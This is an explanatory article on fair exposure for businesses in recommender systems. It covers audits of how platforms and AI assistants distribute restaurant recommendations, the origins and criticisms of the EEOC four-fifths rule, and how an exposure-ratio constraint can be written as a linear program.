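# Fair exposure for businesses in recommender systems: the four-fifths rule as a constraint

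## What do businesses compete for, and what is the four-fifths rule?

A recommender system is software that picks which items to show each user of an app or website. The items might be restaurants on a food-delivery app, or restaurants, shops, hotels and other venues on a local-search service such as Google Maps or Yelp. A screen has room for only a few, so the businesses on a platform compete for visibility, which researchers call exposure. Computer scientists have proposed many limits on how unequally a platform may divide exposure. Under one of these, a ratio rule, no business or group of businesses may get less than 80% of the exposure of the best-placed one. The 80% comes from the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US agencies adopted in 1978 to spot possible discrimination in hiring. No platform is known to enforce the ratio rule across businesses.

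### From scores to exposure

When someone opens a delivery app, the recommender collects the restaurants that are open and can deliver to the address, then scores each one by estimating how much the user would like it. Scoring methods vary a lot. *FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) tried two on the same data from Google's local listings. One divided a business's average rating by its distance from the user. The other was latent factorisation, a standard method that uses patterns in past ratings to predict how much a user would like a place.

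The app then sorts businesses by score and shows the top few. Each showing of one business to one user is an impression. If the app picks partly at random, we count expected impressions. For example, a restaurant with a 30% chance of appearing on each of 1,000 screens has 300 expected impressions.

A showing at the top of the page is worth more than one at the bottom, because many users never scroll that far. Researchers therefore weight each showing by its position and measure exposure as the weighted total. Patro, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety and Sustainability*, used a common logarithmic curve, in which the weight of position *j* is proportional to 1/log₂(*j* + 1). If the first position has a weight of 1, the second has 0.63 and the tenth 0.29. Banerjee, Patro and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing 'Near Me' Services*, instead fitted a curve to clicks on the hotel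 site Trivago, in which each position gets about 14% less weight than the one above it. The two curves nearly agree at the tenth position (0.29 and 0.25) but are far apart by the twentieth (0.23 and 0.05), so the same long list can look fairly equal or very unequal depending on the curve. The simplest option is to give every position a weight of 1, which makes exposure the number of users whose list contains the business, as *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) points out.

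None of these weights measures attention alone. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a study of a platform for one-off work shifts, the chance that a user marked an offer as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points from position 1 to position 16. But the offers weren't in random order, so some of that drop may have occurred because better offers were ranked higher. Clicks on a ranked hotel list have the same problem.

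Sorting by score concentrates exposure because a small difference in score can decide which business gets every impression. If an app has one slot, and two neighboring noodle shops score 0.82 and 0.80 for each of 1,000 users, the first shop gets all 1,000 impressions and the second gets none, even though their scores differ by only about 2%. In practice, users have different tastes and addresses, which spreads the impressions out, but how much depends on the score.

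### How unequal is exposure in practice?

In *FairRec*, Patro and colleagues simulated an app that shows each of 11,172 users in New York City the 20 top-scored places among 855 businesses within five miles of Manhattan. If exposure were shared equally, the least-exposed half of the businesses would get 50% of it. That half got 32% when places were scored by rating divided by distance, and only 5% when they were scored by latent factorisation. The difference is probably because distance varies from user to user, so different places score highest in each neighbourhood, while predicted ratings tend to favour the same places for everyone.

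That was a simulation, and Google's own rankings might have looked different. For *Towards Safety and Sustainability*, Patro and colleagues therefore collected the lists that Google and Yelp returned in 2019 for about 1,000 locations in each of New York and San Francisco. The Yelp data covered 5,702 restaurants in New York. They drew Lorenz curves, which order businesses from least to most exposed and plot their cumulative share of exposure. Equal sharing gives a straight diagonal. The platforms' curves fell well below it in both cities because a small fraction of restaurants got most of the exposure. The researchers also simulated the opposite extreme, an app that always recommends the restaurants with the least exposure so far. This made exposure almost equal but reduced the value of the recommendations to users by 60–70%.

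Banerjee and colleagues checked whether higher-rated restaurants got more exposure in the same two cities. They compared the quarter of restaurants with the most exposure to the quarter with the least. Among New York restaurants in these two groups rated 4.0 or higher, about 52% were in the low-exposure group on Google, compared with about 11% on Yelp. So good ratings went with exposure on Yelp, but much less so on Google. Location explains part of this, because restaurants near popular spots turn up in more searches, whatever their quality.

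All of this is history by now. The newest counts, from 2026, cover AI assistants, which people increasingly ask where to eat, and they show a steeper cut-off. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, listed all 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars that Google showed in two areas of Bali and put 96 different requests to four assistants, 2,208 runs in all. The assistants never recommended 85.6% of the venues. Even among venues with 50 or more ratings, 72.6% never came up. The study made 9,791 recommendations available to share out, about two per venue, so if they had landed at random only some 13% of venues would have missed out. (Norly, the company that ran and paid for the audit, has a commercial interest in the subject, which the paper discloses.)

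The same audit shows that measured inequality depends heavily on which businesses are included. The Gini index is a common measure of inequality. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) explains that 0 means all items get equal exposure and 1 means, roughly, that a single item gets all of it. Pitenin found a Gini of 0.67 among the venues that the assistants recommended, and the leader had only 1.9% of the recommendations. Including the venues that were never recommended raises the index to about 0.95. The exposure ratio, which is the lowest exposure divided by the highest, is even more sensitive, because a single venue with no exposure brings it down to zero.

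Missing information can't fully explain why assistants skip some restaurants. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) tested that explanation in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, using five models and 304 neighbourhoods in five US cities. With open questions, the models didn't mention 94.2% of venues. The researchers then gave each model a fixed list of 100 real venues and asked it to pick ten for each of 320 invented users. That makes 3,200 picks per list, or 32 per venue on average, but 41.5% of the venues were never picked.

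Being widely discussed did help a venue. In the fixed-list test, the number of Yelp reviews predicted a recommendation about fourteen times as strongly as the Yelp rating did. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) found a similar pattern across US cities, where recommended restaurants had three to five times as many reviews as a typical restaurant but ratings at most a tenth of a star higher. Chen and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop, in which recommended places draw visitors who write reviews, and those reviews make further recommendations more likely. They observed the conditions for this loop but not the loop itself.

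The closest recent figure for delivery apps measures revenue rather than exposure. In *Consumption Stimulus with Digital Coupons* (2025), a study of the Chinese app Ele.me in Beijing, large restaurants made up half of the sample and earned about 94% of the revenue. Large restaurants also have bigger kitchens and more regular customers, so we can infer little from this about how much the app's ranking contributed.

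Unequal exposure isn't automatically unfair, either. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* points out that an inequality index measures unfairness only against some target. That target could be equal exposure for everyone or exposure in proportion to quality, the target Banerjee and colleagues had in mind when they compared exposure with ratings.

### What users get out of it

User utility is the value that a user gets from seeing a business. Researchers and platforms can't observe it directly, so they use an estimate, usually the score itself. *FairRec* defines the utility of a list as the sum of its scores divided by the sum for the best possible list, so a list of the top-scored places always has a utility of 1. Welfare is the sum of utilities over all users. Engagement is behaviour that the platform can count, such as clicks, orders or viewing time. It often stands in for welfare because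 people presumably want what they order.

High engagement in the short term can come with less value to users in the long term. *Recommending for a Multi-Sided Marketplace* (Wang, Tao and Zhang, 2024) describes how this happens on food-delivery apps. An app that maximises the chance of an immediate order will favour popular, well-established restaurants. Users then see too narrow a selection and get bored, and new restaurants get so little exposure that they have less reason to stay. As a result, the value to users over a year may well be lower than it could have been.

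Wang and colleagues took the claim about boredom from earlier research and did not test it themselves. They tested a homepage recommender that pursues several goals at once, including exploration, on live users of Uber Eats. Orders and the share of users who came back both increased, and revenue rose by $1.5 million a week. Users coming back is a better sign of welfare than a single order. But the new system also changed how the app ranks whole rows of restaurants, so the gains can't all be credited to a wider spread of exposure. Still, a platform that judges an exposure limit by the orders it loses this week is measuring engagement, and the effect on welfare could be smaller or larger.

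### The rule from employment law

The 80% figure comes from US law on job discrimination, mainly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can break that law in two ways. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, which requires no intent, occurs when a neutral-looking test or requirement disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer can't justify it by the needs of the job.

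The Supreme Court established the idea of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a plant in North Carolina where it had openly kept Black workers in the lowest-paid department. When Title VII took effect in 1965, the company dropped that policy but began requiring a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests from anyone who wanted to start in a better department. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had no evidence that the diploma or the tests predicted good work at the plant, and white employees who had started before the requirements were doing their jobs well. The Court ruled unanimously against Duke Power and held that good intentions would not have made the requirements lawful.

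*Griggs* didn't settle how large a gap has to be to cause concern. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies set a threshold in joint guidelines (29 C.F.R. § 1607.4(D); EEOC, 2024). The agencies compare selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants whom the employer selects. They generally regard a rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as "evidence of adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally don't if it is above four-fifths.

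EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), guidance on hiring software, gives an example in which 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm. Of these, 48 white applicants pass, but only 12 Black applicants do. The rates are 48/80 = 60% and 12/40 = 30%, so the ratio is 30/60 = 0.5, well below 0.8.

If the employer has 60 jobs to fill, it would have to move six of them from white to Black applicants to reach a ratio of 0.8. Moving five would mean hiring 43 of 80 white applicants and 17 of 40 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.79. Moving six gives 42 of 80 and 18 of 40, or 52.5% and 45%, and a ratio of 0.86. The employer could also reach 0.8 by hiring no additional Black applicants and cutting the white hires from 48 to 30. Both changes satisfy the rule, but they affect the applicants very differently.

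The guideline has exceptions, most of which concern sample size. If an employer hires 3 of 5 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is again 0.5, but chance could easily produce that gap, and the agencies may disregard it because the numbers are so small. A huge employer that hires 60% of 10,000 men and 54% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.9, even though chance would almost never produce that difference. The agencies may still treat such a gap as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. They may do the same when an employer has discouraged a group from applying, since people who never apply aren't counted in the selection rate. They may also excuse a large gap when a special recruiting drive has made the pool of minority or female applicants atypical.

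The four-fifths rule is a first screen. The EEOC called it "merely a rule of thumb", useful for deciding where to look harder, and courts give it less weight than the EEOC does. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) mainly criticizes computer scientists for mistaking the ratio for the law. It says that failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Judges prefer tests of statistical significance, and they also argue about which population to use for comparison. In a case about firefighters in Brooklyn, for example, that could be the people of Brooklyn or of all New York City.

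An employer who fails the screen can still win by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For a test, this usually requires a validation study, which provides evidence that people who score higher do the job better or that the test covers what the job involves. A fire department may keep a strength test that many more women than men fail if the job really requires that strength. Even then, the employer may lose if another test would predict performance about as well and exclude fewer people. This last condition matters especially for software, because developers often produce several versions of about equal quality on the way to the final one. The EEOC warned in 2023 that an employer who considered a less discriminatory version and didn't adopt it might be liable. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact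 cases low priority.

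## How does a rule about hiring become a rule about impressions?

The four-fifths rule is about job applicants, but restaurants on a delivery app don't apply or get rejected. The app shows some of them more often than others. Anyone applying the rule to exposure therefore has to decide what counts as selection and what takes the place of the applicants. These decisions can matter more than the 80% figure, because depending on them, the same impressions can pass the rule, fail it because one group gets too little exposure, or fail it because the other group does.

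### From a guideline to a formula

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the guideline into a formula that a computer can check on any table of data. Each row describes a person. It has a protected attribute X, such as race (1 for the majority group, 0 for the minority), some other attributes Y, and a yes-or-no outcome C, such as "will hire". By their definition, the data have disparate impact if

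Pr(C = yes | X = 0) / Pr(C = yes | X = 1) ≤ τ = 0.8

The ratio is the minority group's selection rate divided by the majority's. For the EEOC's personality test, it is again 0.5. As acknowledged in a footnote, the definition ignores statistical significance and leaves out everyone who isn't in the data.

Feldman and colleagues wanted to check data before anyone built a hiring algorithm on it. An algorithm without data on race can still disadvantage a racial group through facts correlated with race, such as address. But if nobody can predict race from the other columns, no algorithm restricted to those columns can fail the 0.8 test by much. They proved that if an algorithm fails the test and selects a share β of the minority group, its decisions can be used to predict people's group with an average error of at most 1/2 − β/8, where 1/2 is no better than a coin flip. Likewise, cuisine and address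 are strong clues to a restaurant owner's ethnicity, so a recommender can treat owners of different ethnicities very differently without any data on ethnicity.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, made two changes. They replaced 80% with any percentage p, and they made the rule work in both directions:

min(rate₁/rate₀, rate₀/rate₁) ≥ p/100

Now it doesn't matter which group is the majority, because the smaller rate is always divided by the larger. They also used the ratio as a constraint that an algorithm has to meet during training, not only as a test to run afterwards.

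The four-fifths ratio is hard to impose directly on the algorithms Zafar and colleagues studied, which accept everyone on one side of a boundary. Moving the boundary slightly usually leaves the ratio unchanged, but the ratio jumps when the boundary crosses a person. Standard optimisation methods work poorly on such a function, so Zafar and colleagues instead limited the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary, which changes more smoothly. A recommender that picks partly at random avoids the problem because the exposure it gives is a sum of probabilities, which can change gradually. Singh and Joachims treated rankings this way in 2018.

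### The ratio in ad auctions

The rule reached impressions through advertising. Earlier research had found that Google showed an ad for a career-coaching service, which promoted high-paying jobs, more often to simulated men than to simulated women. The advertiser may not have intended this. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, someone who bids the same for everybody will mostly win men. Nasr and Tschantz (2019), in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, designed ways of bidding that keep the gap within a limit, and they modelled one of their limits on the four-fifths rule:

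r · pᵢ · nⱼ ≤ pⱼ · nᵢ + K

Here nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of ads the advertiser has shown to groups i and j, pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities that an available ad slot belongs to each group, and r is the threshold, for example 0.8. The limit must also hold when i and j are swapped. If K is zero, dividing both sides by pᵢpⱼ gives r · (nⱼ/pⱼ) ≤ nᵢ/pᵢ. With r = 0.8, neither group's ad count, divided by its share of available slots, may fall below 80% of the other's.

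K is needed because the limit has to hold after every auction. Suppose men and women each supply half of the slots, and the first ad goes to a man. The left side is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, and the right side is just K. If K were zero, any first ad would break the rule, so the advertiser could never show one. With K = 5, a value from one of the paper's simulations, the advertiser can show the ad to 12 men before the first woman sees it. K matters less as the counts grow. Once 1,000 women have seen the ad, the maximum for men is 1,262, compared with 1,250 if K were zero.

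Such limits also change how much an impression is worth. Nasr and Tschantz illustrate this with a simpler limit: the numbers of men and women who see an ad may differ by at most one. An advertiser values every viewer at 20, while competitors bid about 21 for women and 5 for men. The next three viewers are a woman and then two men. If the advertiser skips the woman, it can win only one of the men. If it pays 21 for her, it loses 1 but can also win the second man, which gains it 15. It therefore makes sense to pay more for the woman's impression than it is worth on its own. Similarly, an app under an exposure limit might show a slightly less suitable restaurant now so that it can show a popular one more often later.

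The evidence for these strategies comes from simulations. Nasr and Tschantz used real bids from Yahoo in 2002–03, but the data didn't include the viewers' gender, so they drew the prices for men and women from the same set. They used invented bids to study what happens when women cost more to reach.

Their rule also compares the people who see one advertiser's ad, whereas a rule for businesses compares the businesses that people see. Researchers use ratios to compare exposure in recommendation, but no platform is known to apply the 0.8 threshold to businesses. A platform that did might not need K if it applied the threshold to expected impressions, because it could choose probabilities that satisfy the ratio before the first user arrives. If it instead adjusted to actual counts as they came in, it would need some allowance, especially for new businesses, which start with zero impressions.

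### What replaces the applicants?

*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) describes a hiring case that closely resembles a recommender system. A platform searches candidate profiles and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the selection rate has no obvious denominator. It could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the same industry, or everyone with the right qualifications. The result of the test depends heavily on this choice, and a company can choose a denominator that lets it pass.

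Businesses raise the same question of what to divide by, and there are at least three reasonable choices. Suppose an app has 100 restaurants. The ten run by minority owners get 5,000 impressions in a month, and the other 90 get 95,000.

The simplest option is the number of businesses. The second is the number of eligible requests. A restaurant gets one eligible request each time a user opens the app while the restaurant is open and can deliver to the user's address. Suppose the ten restaurants had 50,000 eligible requests in total, and the other 90 had 1,000,000. The third option is predicted relevance, which weights each eligible request by the app's estimate of how likely the user would be to order from that restaurant. Suppose these estimates add up to 4,000 for the ten restaurants and 100,000 for the other 90.

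| Exposure divided by | Ten minority-owned restaurants | Other 90 restaurants | Exposure ratio | Impressions for the ten that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 5,000 / 10 = 500 | 95,000 / 90 ≈ 1,056 | 0.47 (fail) | 8,164 to 12,195 |
| Eligible requests | 5,000 / 50,000 = 10% | 95,000 / 1,000,000 = 9.5% | 0.95 (pass) | 3,847 to 5,882 |
| Predicted relevance | 5,000 / 4,000 = 1.25 | 95,000 / 100,000 = 0.95 | 0.76 (fail, reversed) | 3,101 to 4,761 |

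The last column shows how many of the 100,000 impressions the ten restaurants could have without breaking the rule in either direction. The first range doesn't overlap with the other two, so no way of dividing the impressions passes all three tests. The ten restaurants need at least 3,164 more impressions to pass the test per business, but they already have 239 too many to pass the test per unit of relevance.

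The first two tests disagree because the average minority-owned restaurant was eligible for only 5,000 requests, compared with about 11,100 for the others. When the ten minority-owned restaurants were eligible, the app showed them about as often as the others. They may have been eligible less often because they have shorter opening hours, because they are in areas where fewer people order in, or because the app gave them a smaller delivery area. Dividing by eligible requests treats all of these causes as given, including the one the app controls. This resembles an employer who discourages a group from applying and then points to an equal selection rate.

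Counting per business has the opposite weakness, because it can require more impressions than a business could receive. A restaurant with 300 eligible requests can't get 500 impressions if the app can show it only once per request.

The second and third tests disagree because the app predicts slightly lower relevance for the ten restaurants, an average of 0.08 per eligible request compared with 0.10 for the others. If those predictions are right, the app already shows the ten more than their relevance would justify. But if it underestimates their relevance by a fifth, their true total relevance is 5,000. They then get 1.00 impression per unit of relevance, the ratio goes back up to 0.95, and the apparent favouritism disappears. Such an error is quite plausible if the predictions are based on past orders, because the app has little data on restaurants it rarely showed.

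Raghavan and Kim see an advantage in tests that compare only selection rates. If an employer discriminated in the past, its records of who was a good hire may reflect that discrimination, and a test that doesn't use those records isn't affected by their bias. Dividing exposure by predicted relevance removes this protection. But a test that ignores relevance doesn't distinguish a good recommender from a useless one, so an app that picked restaurants at random would pass it almost perfectly.

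They suggest checking the predictions separately for each group. An app could do this by taking the requests where it predicts a 10% chance of an order and checking whether about 10% lead to one, both for minority-owned restaurants and for the others. An employer can't see how well rejected applicants would have performed, and an app likewise can't see whether users would have ordered from a restaurant it didn't show. But an app can find out by showing a few restaurants at random, while hiring a few applicants at random is much harder.

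### Relevance in "near me" searches

For searches such as "restaurants near me", Banerjee and colleagues prefer to divide by relevance. Their condition is

Eᵢ/Vᵢ = Eⱼ/Vⱼ for every pair of businesses i and j

where E is a business's exposure and V is its relevance, both added up over many searches. They note that a platform could allow some tolerance instead of strict equality. Requiring the lowest E/V to be at least 80% of the highest would make this a four-fifths rule for relevance.

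On Google, Yelp and Booking.com, places farther from the searched location generally ranked lower, which helps restaurants near popular spots. Banerjee and colleagues accept that results should be nearby, but they think a business should be able to make up for a poor location with better quality. Dividing impressions by eligible requests wouldn't achieve this, because a restaurant near a popular spot is eligible for more searches and would keep its advantage.

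Banerjee and colleagues measured relevance by a business's average rating, so the share of exposure it should get depends on where the rating scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, a restaurant with 5 stars should get only 1.25 times the exposure of one with 4 stars. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, the same restaurants would have ratings of 4 and 3, and the better one should get 1.33 times as much. A ratio makes sense only if zero means "none", which is true of a predicted chance of ordering but not of a star rating. The average rating is also the same for every user, near or far. They say that other measures could include distance, and a delivery app would need a measure that does.

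### Groups or single businesses?

The law compares groups, but a platform may also worry about small restaurants in general, whoever owns them, so it might apply the rule to every pair of businesses. This would make the rule much stricter.

Take 100 businesses and look at their shares of all impressions. A business has the smallest possible share, x, when the other 99 all have the most that the rule then allows, x/0.8. Since the shares add up to 1,

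x + 99x/0.8 = 1, so x ≈ 0.80%.

A business has the largest possible share, y, when the other 99 all have the least allowed, 0.8y:

y + 99 × 0.8y = 1, so y ≈ 1.25%.

Every business must therefore have between 0.80% and 1.25% of the impressions, where an equal share would be 1%. The shares can't vary independently within that range, because if one business has 1.25%, all the others must have almost exactly 1%. Real exposure is much less equal. In the Bali audit of AI assistants, the leading venue got about 13 times the average among the venues that the assistants recommended at all.

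Chance can also make an app fail the rule when single businesses are compared. Suppose an app gives 100 restaurants the same probability of appearing. If they average 100 impressions each, the least-shown restaurant will typically have about 75 and the most-shown about 125, a ratio of 0.6. With an average of 1,000 impressions, the ratio would be about 0.85. An app that treats every restaurant identically would therefore fail the rule if it were applied to actual counts over a short period. The rule works better with expected impressions or with counts over a longer period.

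Comparing groups reduces the noise and leaves the app far more freedom, although a group can pass while most of its members get nothing.

### Objections to the translation

Watkins and colleagues think that the translation went wrong long before anyone applied it to restaurants. They trace how the wording changed between the federal guideline and Feldman's formula:

1. "Evidence of" disparate impact became the definition of it. Under the guideline, a low ratio leads to questions that an employer can answer. Under the formula, the low ratio settles the matter.
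2. The "selection rate" became the rate of any positive outcome. This took the rule out of employment but kept the assumption that a yes is good. A job offer usually is, but an impression at the bottom of a page may be worth almost nothing.
3. Race, sex and ethnic groups became any attribute with two values. "Minority-owned" covers many different groups, and one may get plenty of exposure while another gets hardly any.
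4. The group with the highest rate became the majority group, although these can be different groups.
5. The data set became the relevant population. Restaurants that have already left the app, perhaps because nobody saw them, aren't in the data.

The fourth change, comparing each group with the largest group instead of the one with the highest rate, can alter the result. Suppose the largest group of restaurants has an exposure rate of 9%, and two smaller groups have 12% and 8%. The 8% group passes when compared with the largest group, because 8/9 is 0.89, but fails when compared with the highest rate, because 8/12 is 0.67. To fix this, Watkins and colleagues propose dividing each group's rate by the highest rate and using the lowest result, which is the exposure ratio. This doesn't undo the other changes, and Watkins and colleagues ask computer scientists to stop calling any such number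 "disparate impact".

Watkins and colleagues worry about this because the 80% threshold has spread through software. In early 2022 they looked at seven toolkits for checking whether algorithms are fair, and six suggested it. One of them, Aequitas, also applied it to other measures, such as error rates. Together the toolkits had at least 600,000 downloads, although a download doesn't show that anyone relied on the threshold. The exception was Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. Its documentation page *Common fairness metrics* warns of "one very common misuse" in connection with the four-fifths rule. Watkins and colleagues also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took 80% from another toolkit.

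If a company believes that passing the ratio makes it compliant, it may adjust its data until the number looks right and never find out what caused the gap. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) describes employers who instead dropped tests that failed the ratio, objective or not, because they feared an investigation.

Raghavan and Kim agree that the ratio was never a legal rule, but most of their objections would apply even if it had been. One is that very selective processes, which recommenders usually are, fail the test over smaller gaps in selection rates. If an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails. If it hires 90% and 73%, the ratio is 0.81 and it passes, although the second gap affects far more people.

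This objection seems weaker for exposure than for jobs. A single applicant barely notices the difference between a 2% and a 1.5% chance of being hired. But impressions add up for the same business, so at those rates a restaurant with 100,000 eligible requests gets 1,500 impressions instead of 2,000. Losing a quarter of its chances to win a customer could matter a lot, so the ratio of impressions measures a difference that the owner feels.

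Another objection to the hiring rule applies more fully to impressions. Many hiring algorithms score or rank applicants, and Raghavan and Kim point out that a company can then choose a cut-off at which the groups' selection rates are equal, even if the ranking strongly favours one group. Similarly, an app could count a restaurant as "shown" if it appears anywhere in the first 50 results, and then put one group's restaurants mostly near the bottom of those 50. Weighting impressions by position largely prevents this, as long as the weights reflect what users look at.

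They worry mainly about developers building the ratio into an algorithm instead of using it to examine one. An expert comparing several hiring tests can ask why one excludes more women and whether the part responsible is necessary. A program set to find the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8 will return one without answering those questions. The result also depends on the data. A model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later, and a company can choose data on which its model passes. An app can handle changing conditions more easily because it can count its impressions every day and adjust, but its operator still chooses the area, the period and the denominator.

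They still want to keep such tests, though. Comparing selection rates directs attention to "a world where there are no significant differences" between groups, and makes companies explain the differences that exist. It can also push companies to look for better options, since models of nearly equal accuracy sometimes differ a lot in how they treat groups. Recommenders have many such near-ties, like the one between the two noodle shops.

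### Does 0.8 need the law behind it?

A platform can answer many of these objections by making no legal claim. If it decides that no group of restaurants should get less than 80% of another group's exposure rate, it has set a design target that needs no court's approval, like a target for delivery times. It can also say that meeting the target proves nothing about discrimination. This answers the complaint about confusing the ratio with the law, but not the objections about denominators, cut-offs and hidden causes, which apply to any target.

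It also removes the only obvious reason for choosing 0.8, and the number's history doesn't provide another. Watkins and colleagues traced it to California's 1972 guidelines and found no official explanation. According to people involved, some drafters wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. They also wanted a test that staff could apply without statistical training. A few years later, federal officials needed a way to sort through as many as 80,000 investigations a year, and a simple cut-off helped them concentrate on the largest gaps.

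Those were sensible reasons for a screen, but they don't apply to a constraint. An agency uses a screen at 0.8 to decide which gaps it can leave alone for now, whereas a constraint at 0.8 limits how large a gap an algorithm may create. If a larger gap would bring more orders, the algorithm will usually go up to the limit, so the exact number affects businesses. Between 100 single restaurants, a threshold of 0.7 would allow shares from 0.70% to 1.42%, and a threshold of 0.9 would allow only 0.90% to 1.11%.

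Zafar and colleagues offer a way to avoid picking the ratio in advance. The second version of their method, designed with the employer's defence of business necessity in mind, sets a maximum loss of accuracy and then makes outcomes as equal as possible within that limit. An app could likewise limit users' loss of utility to 2% and then find the highest exposure ratio it can reach. It would still have to justify the 2%, but it would do so by considering how much its users should give up, rather than by relying on a ratio that a California committee agreed on in 1972.

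## How is the rule written as a linear program?

Once a platform has chosen a threshold and a denominator, it must decide which business to show to which user while giving up as little user utility as possible. This is a linear program because the platform maximises a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. The main reason for writing the rule this way is that standard algorithms find the best solution to linear programs efficiently.

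### Variables, objective and exposure

Take an app that shows each user one business. The variable p(u,b) is the probability that the app shows business b to user u, and the table of all these probabilities is the app's policy. The number v(u,b) is the app's estimate of the utility that user u gets from seeing business b. The app chooses the probabilities that maximise welfare:

Σ v(u,b) · p(u,b), summed over all users and businesses

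No probability may be negative, and each user's probabilities must add up to 1. The exposure of a business is the sum of its column in the table:

E(b) = Σ p(u,b), summed over all users

With no other limits, the best policy shows every user their top-scored business with probability 1, which is what sorting by score does. The app can then treat each user separately. An exposure rule links users' results, because whether one user should see a business depends on how many others see it.

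Because the variables are probabilities, the app can solve a linear program. Deciding yes or no for every pair of user and business would require an integer program, which can take far longer to solve.

### One extra variable

The rule requires that E(b)/E(c) ≥ τ for every pair of businesses b and c. A ratio of two variables isn't a weighted sum, but multiplying both sides by E(c) gives

E(b) ≥ τ · E(c)

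which is a linear limit, because τ is a fixed number. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, write the rule this way for algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions about people. With n groups, they need n(n − 1) such limits, one for each ordered pair. That is fine for a handful of groups. For single businesses it gets out of hand: the 5,702 New York restaurants in the Yelp data from 2019 would need about 32.5 million limits.

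One extra variable, M, brings the number down to 2n, or 11,404 for the same restaurants:

τM ≤ E(b) ≤ M for every business b

M is a ceiling on exposure, and τM is the matching floor. If every business's exposure lies between them, the lowest exposure is at least τM and the highest is at most M, so the ratio of lowest to highest is at least τ. Conversely, if a policy satisfies the rule for every pair, setting M to the highest exposure satisfies all 2n limits. The two versions therefore allow the same policies.

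The solver, not the platform, sets M along with the probabilities, so the floor τM rises and falls with the ceiling M. The threshold τ has to be a fixed number, because if it were also a variable, τM would be a product of two variables and the program would no longer be linear.

### Which denominators keep it linear?

The three denominators from the hiring analogy (the number of businesses, eligible requests and predicted relevance) are known before the app chooses its policy. If d(b) is the denominator for business b, the limits become τM ≤ E(b)/d(b) ≤ M. Because d(b) is a known number, E(b)/d(b) is still a weighted sum. Comparing groups works the same way, with E and d summed over each group's members.

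Clicks per impression are different, because the policy determines both the clicks and the impressions. If two policies satisfy a set of linear limits, flipping a coin to choose between them also satisfies those limits. A limit on clicks per impression can break this property. Suppose an app compares two noodle shops, and keen users click on either shop 10% of the time, while casual users click 2% of the time.

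- Policy 1 shows shop A to 900 keen users and shop B to 100 keen users. Both shops get clicks on 10% of impressions, so the ratio is 1.
- Policy 2 shows A to 100 casual users and B to 900 casual users. Both get clicks on 2% of impressions, and the ratio is again 1.
- A coin flip between the policies gives A an average of 450 keen and 50 casual users, and B the reverse. A now gets 46 clicks from 500 impressions (9.2%) and B gets 14 (2.8%), a ratio of 0.30.

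Celis, Huang and colleagues get around this by fixing the bounds in advance. "At least 4% of impressions lead to a click" is linear because it means that clicks minus 0.04 times impressions can't be negative. Their method divides the possible rates into narrow bands, solves one program for each band, and keeps the best result. It needs about τ/ε programs, where ε is the allowed error in the rule. With τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, that is 80 programs, but an error of one percentage point is large when typical click rates are only a few per cent. Reducing the error to 0.1 points takes 800 programs.

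*Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) uses the same step for ad audiences. It constrains the share of an ad's viewers who belong to each group, for example by requiring that at least 40% be women. The total number of viewers depends on the policy, but the 40% is fixed, so multiplying both sides by the total gives a linear constraint on how often the ad reaches each group.

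### When is there no solution?

If the app may show any business to any user, a solution always exists. Showing every business to every user with probability 1/n gives all businesses the same exposure, which satisfies any threshold up to 1. If the rule divides exposure by another denominator d(b), the app can make the probabilities proportional to d(b). These policies may be terrible for users, but they guarantee that the solver has a feasible policy to improve on.

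Delivery zones can remove that guarantee. Suppose 100 users share three restaurants, and one of them delivers to only 10 users. That restaurant can get at most 10 impressions. The other two must split at least 90, so one of them gets at least 45, and the ratio can't exceed 10/45, or about 0.22.

If each user's probabilities could add up to less than 1, an app could technically comply by leaving screens blank. It could cut the two larger restaurants to 12.5 impressions each and show nothing to 65 of the 100 users. This resembles the employer who satisfies the four-fifths rule by hiring fewer people from the favoured group.

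Dividing by eligible requests solves the problem in this example, since the small restaurant then needs impressions only in proportion to the ten users it can reach. But it causes a new problem when some restaurants face more competition than others. The only restaurant in a suburb gets 100% of its eligible requests, while ten restaurants that share the same downtown users get 10% on average. No policy can raise the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest above 0.1 unless the app stops showing the suburban restaurant to people who have no other choice.

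Capacity limits cause similar failures. If two restaurants share 100 users, and one kitchen can handle only the orders from 40 impressions, the other must take 60, which makes the ratio 0.67.

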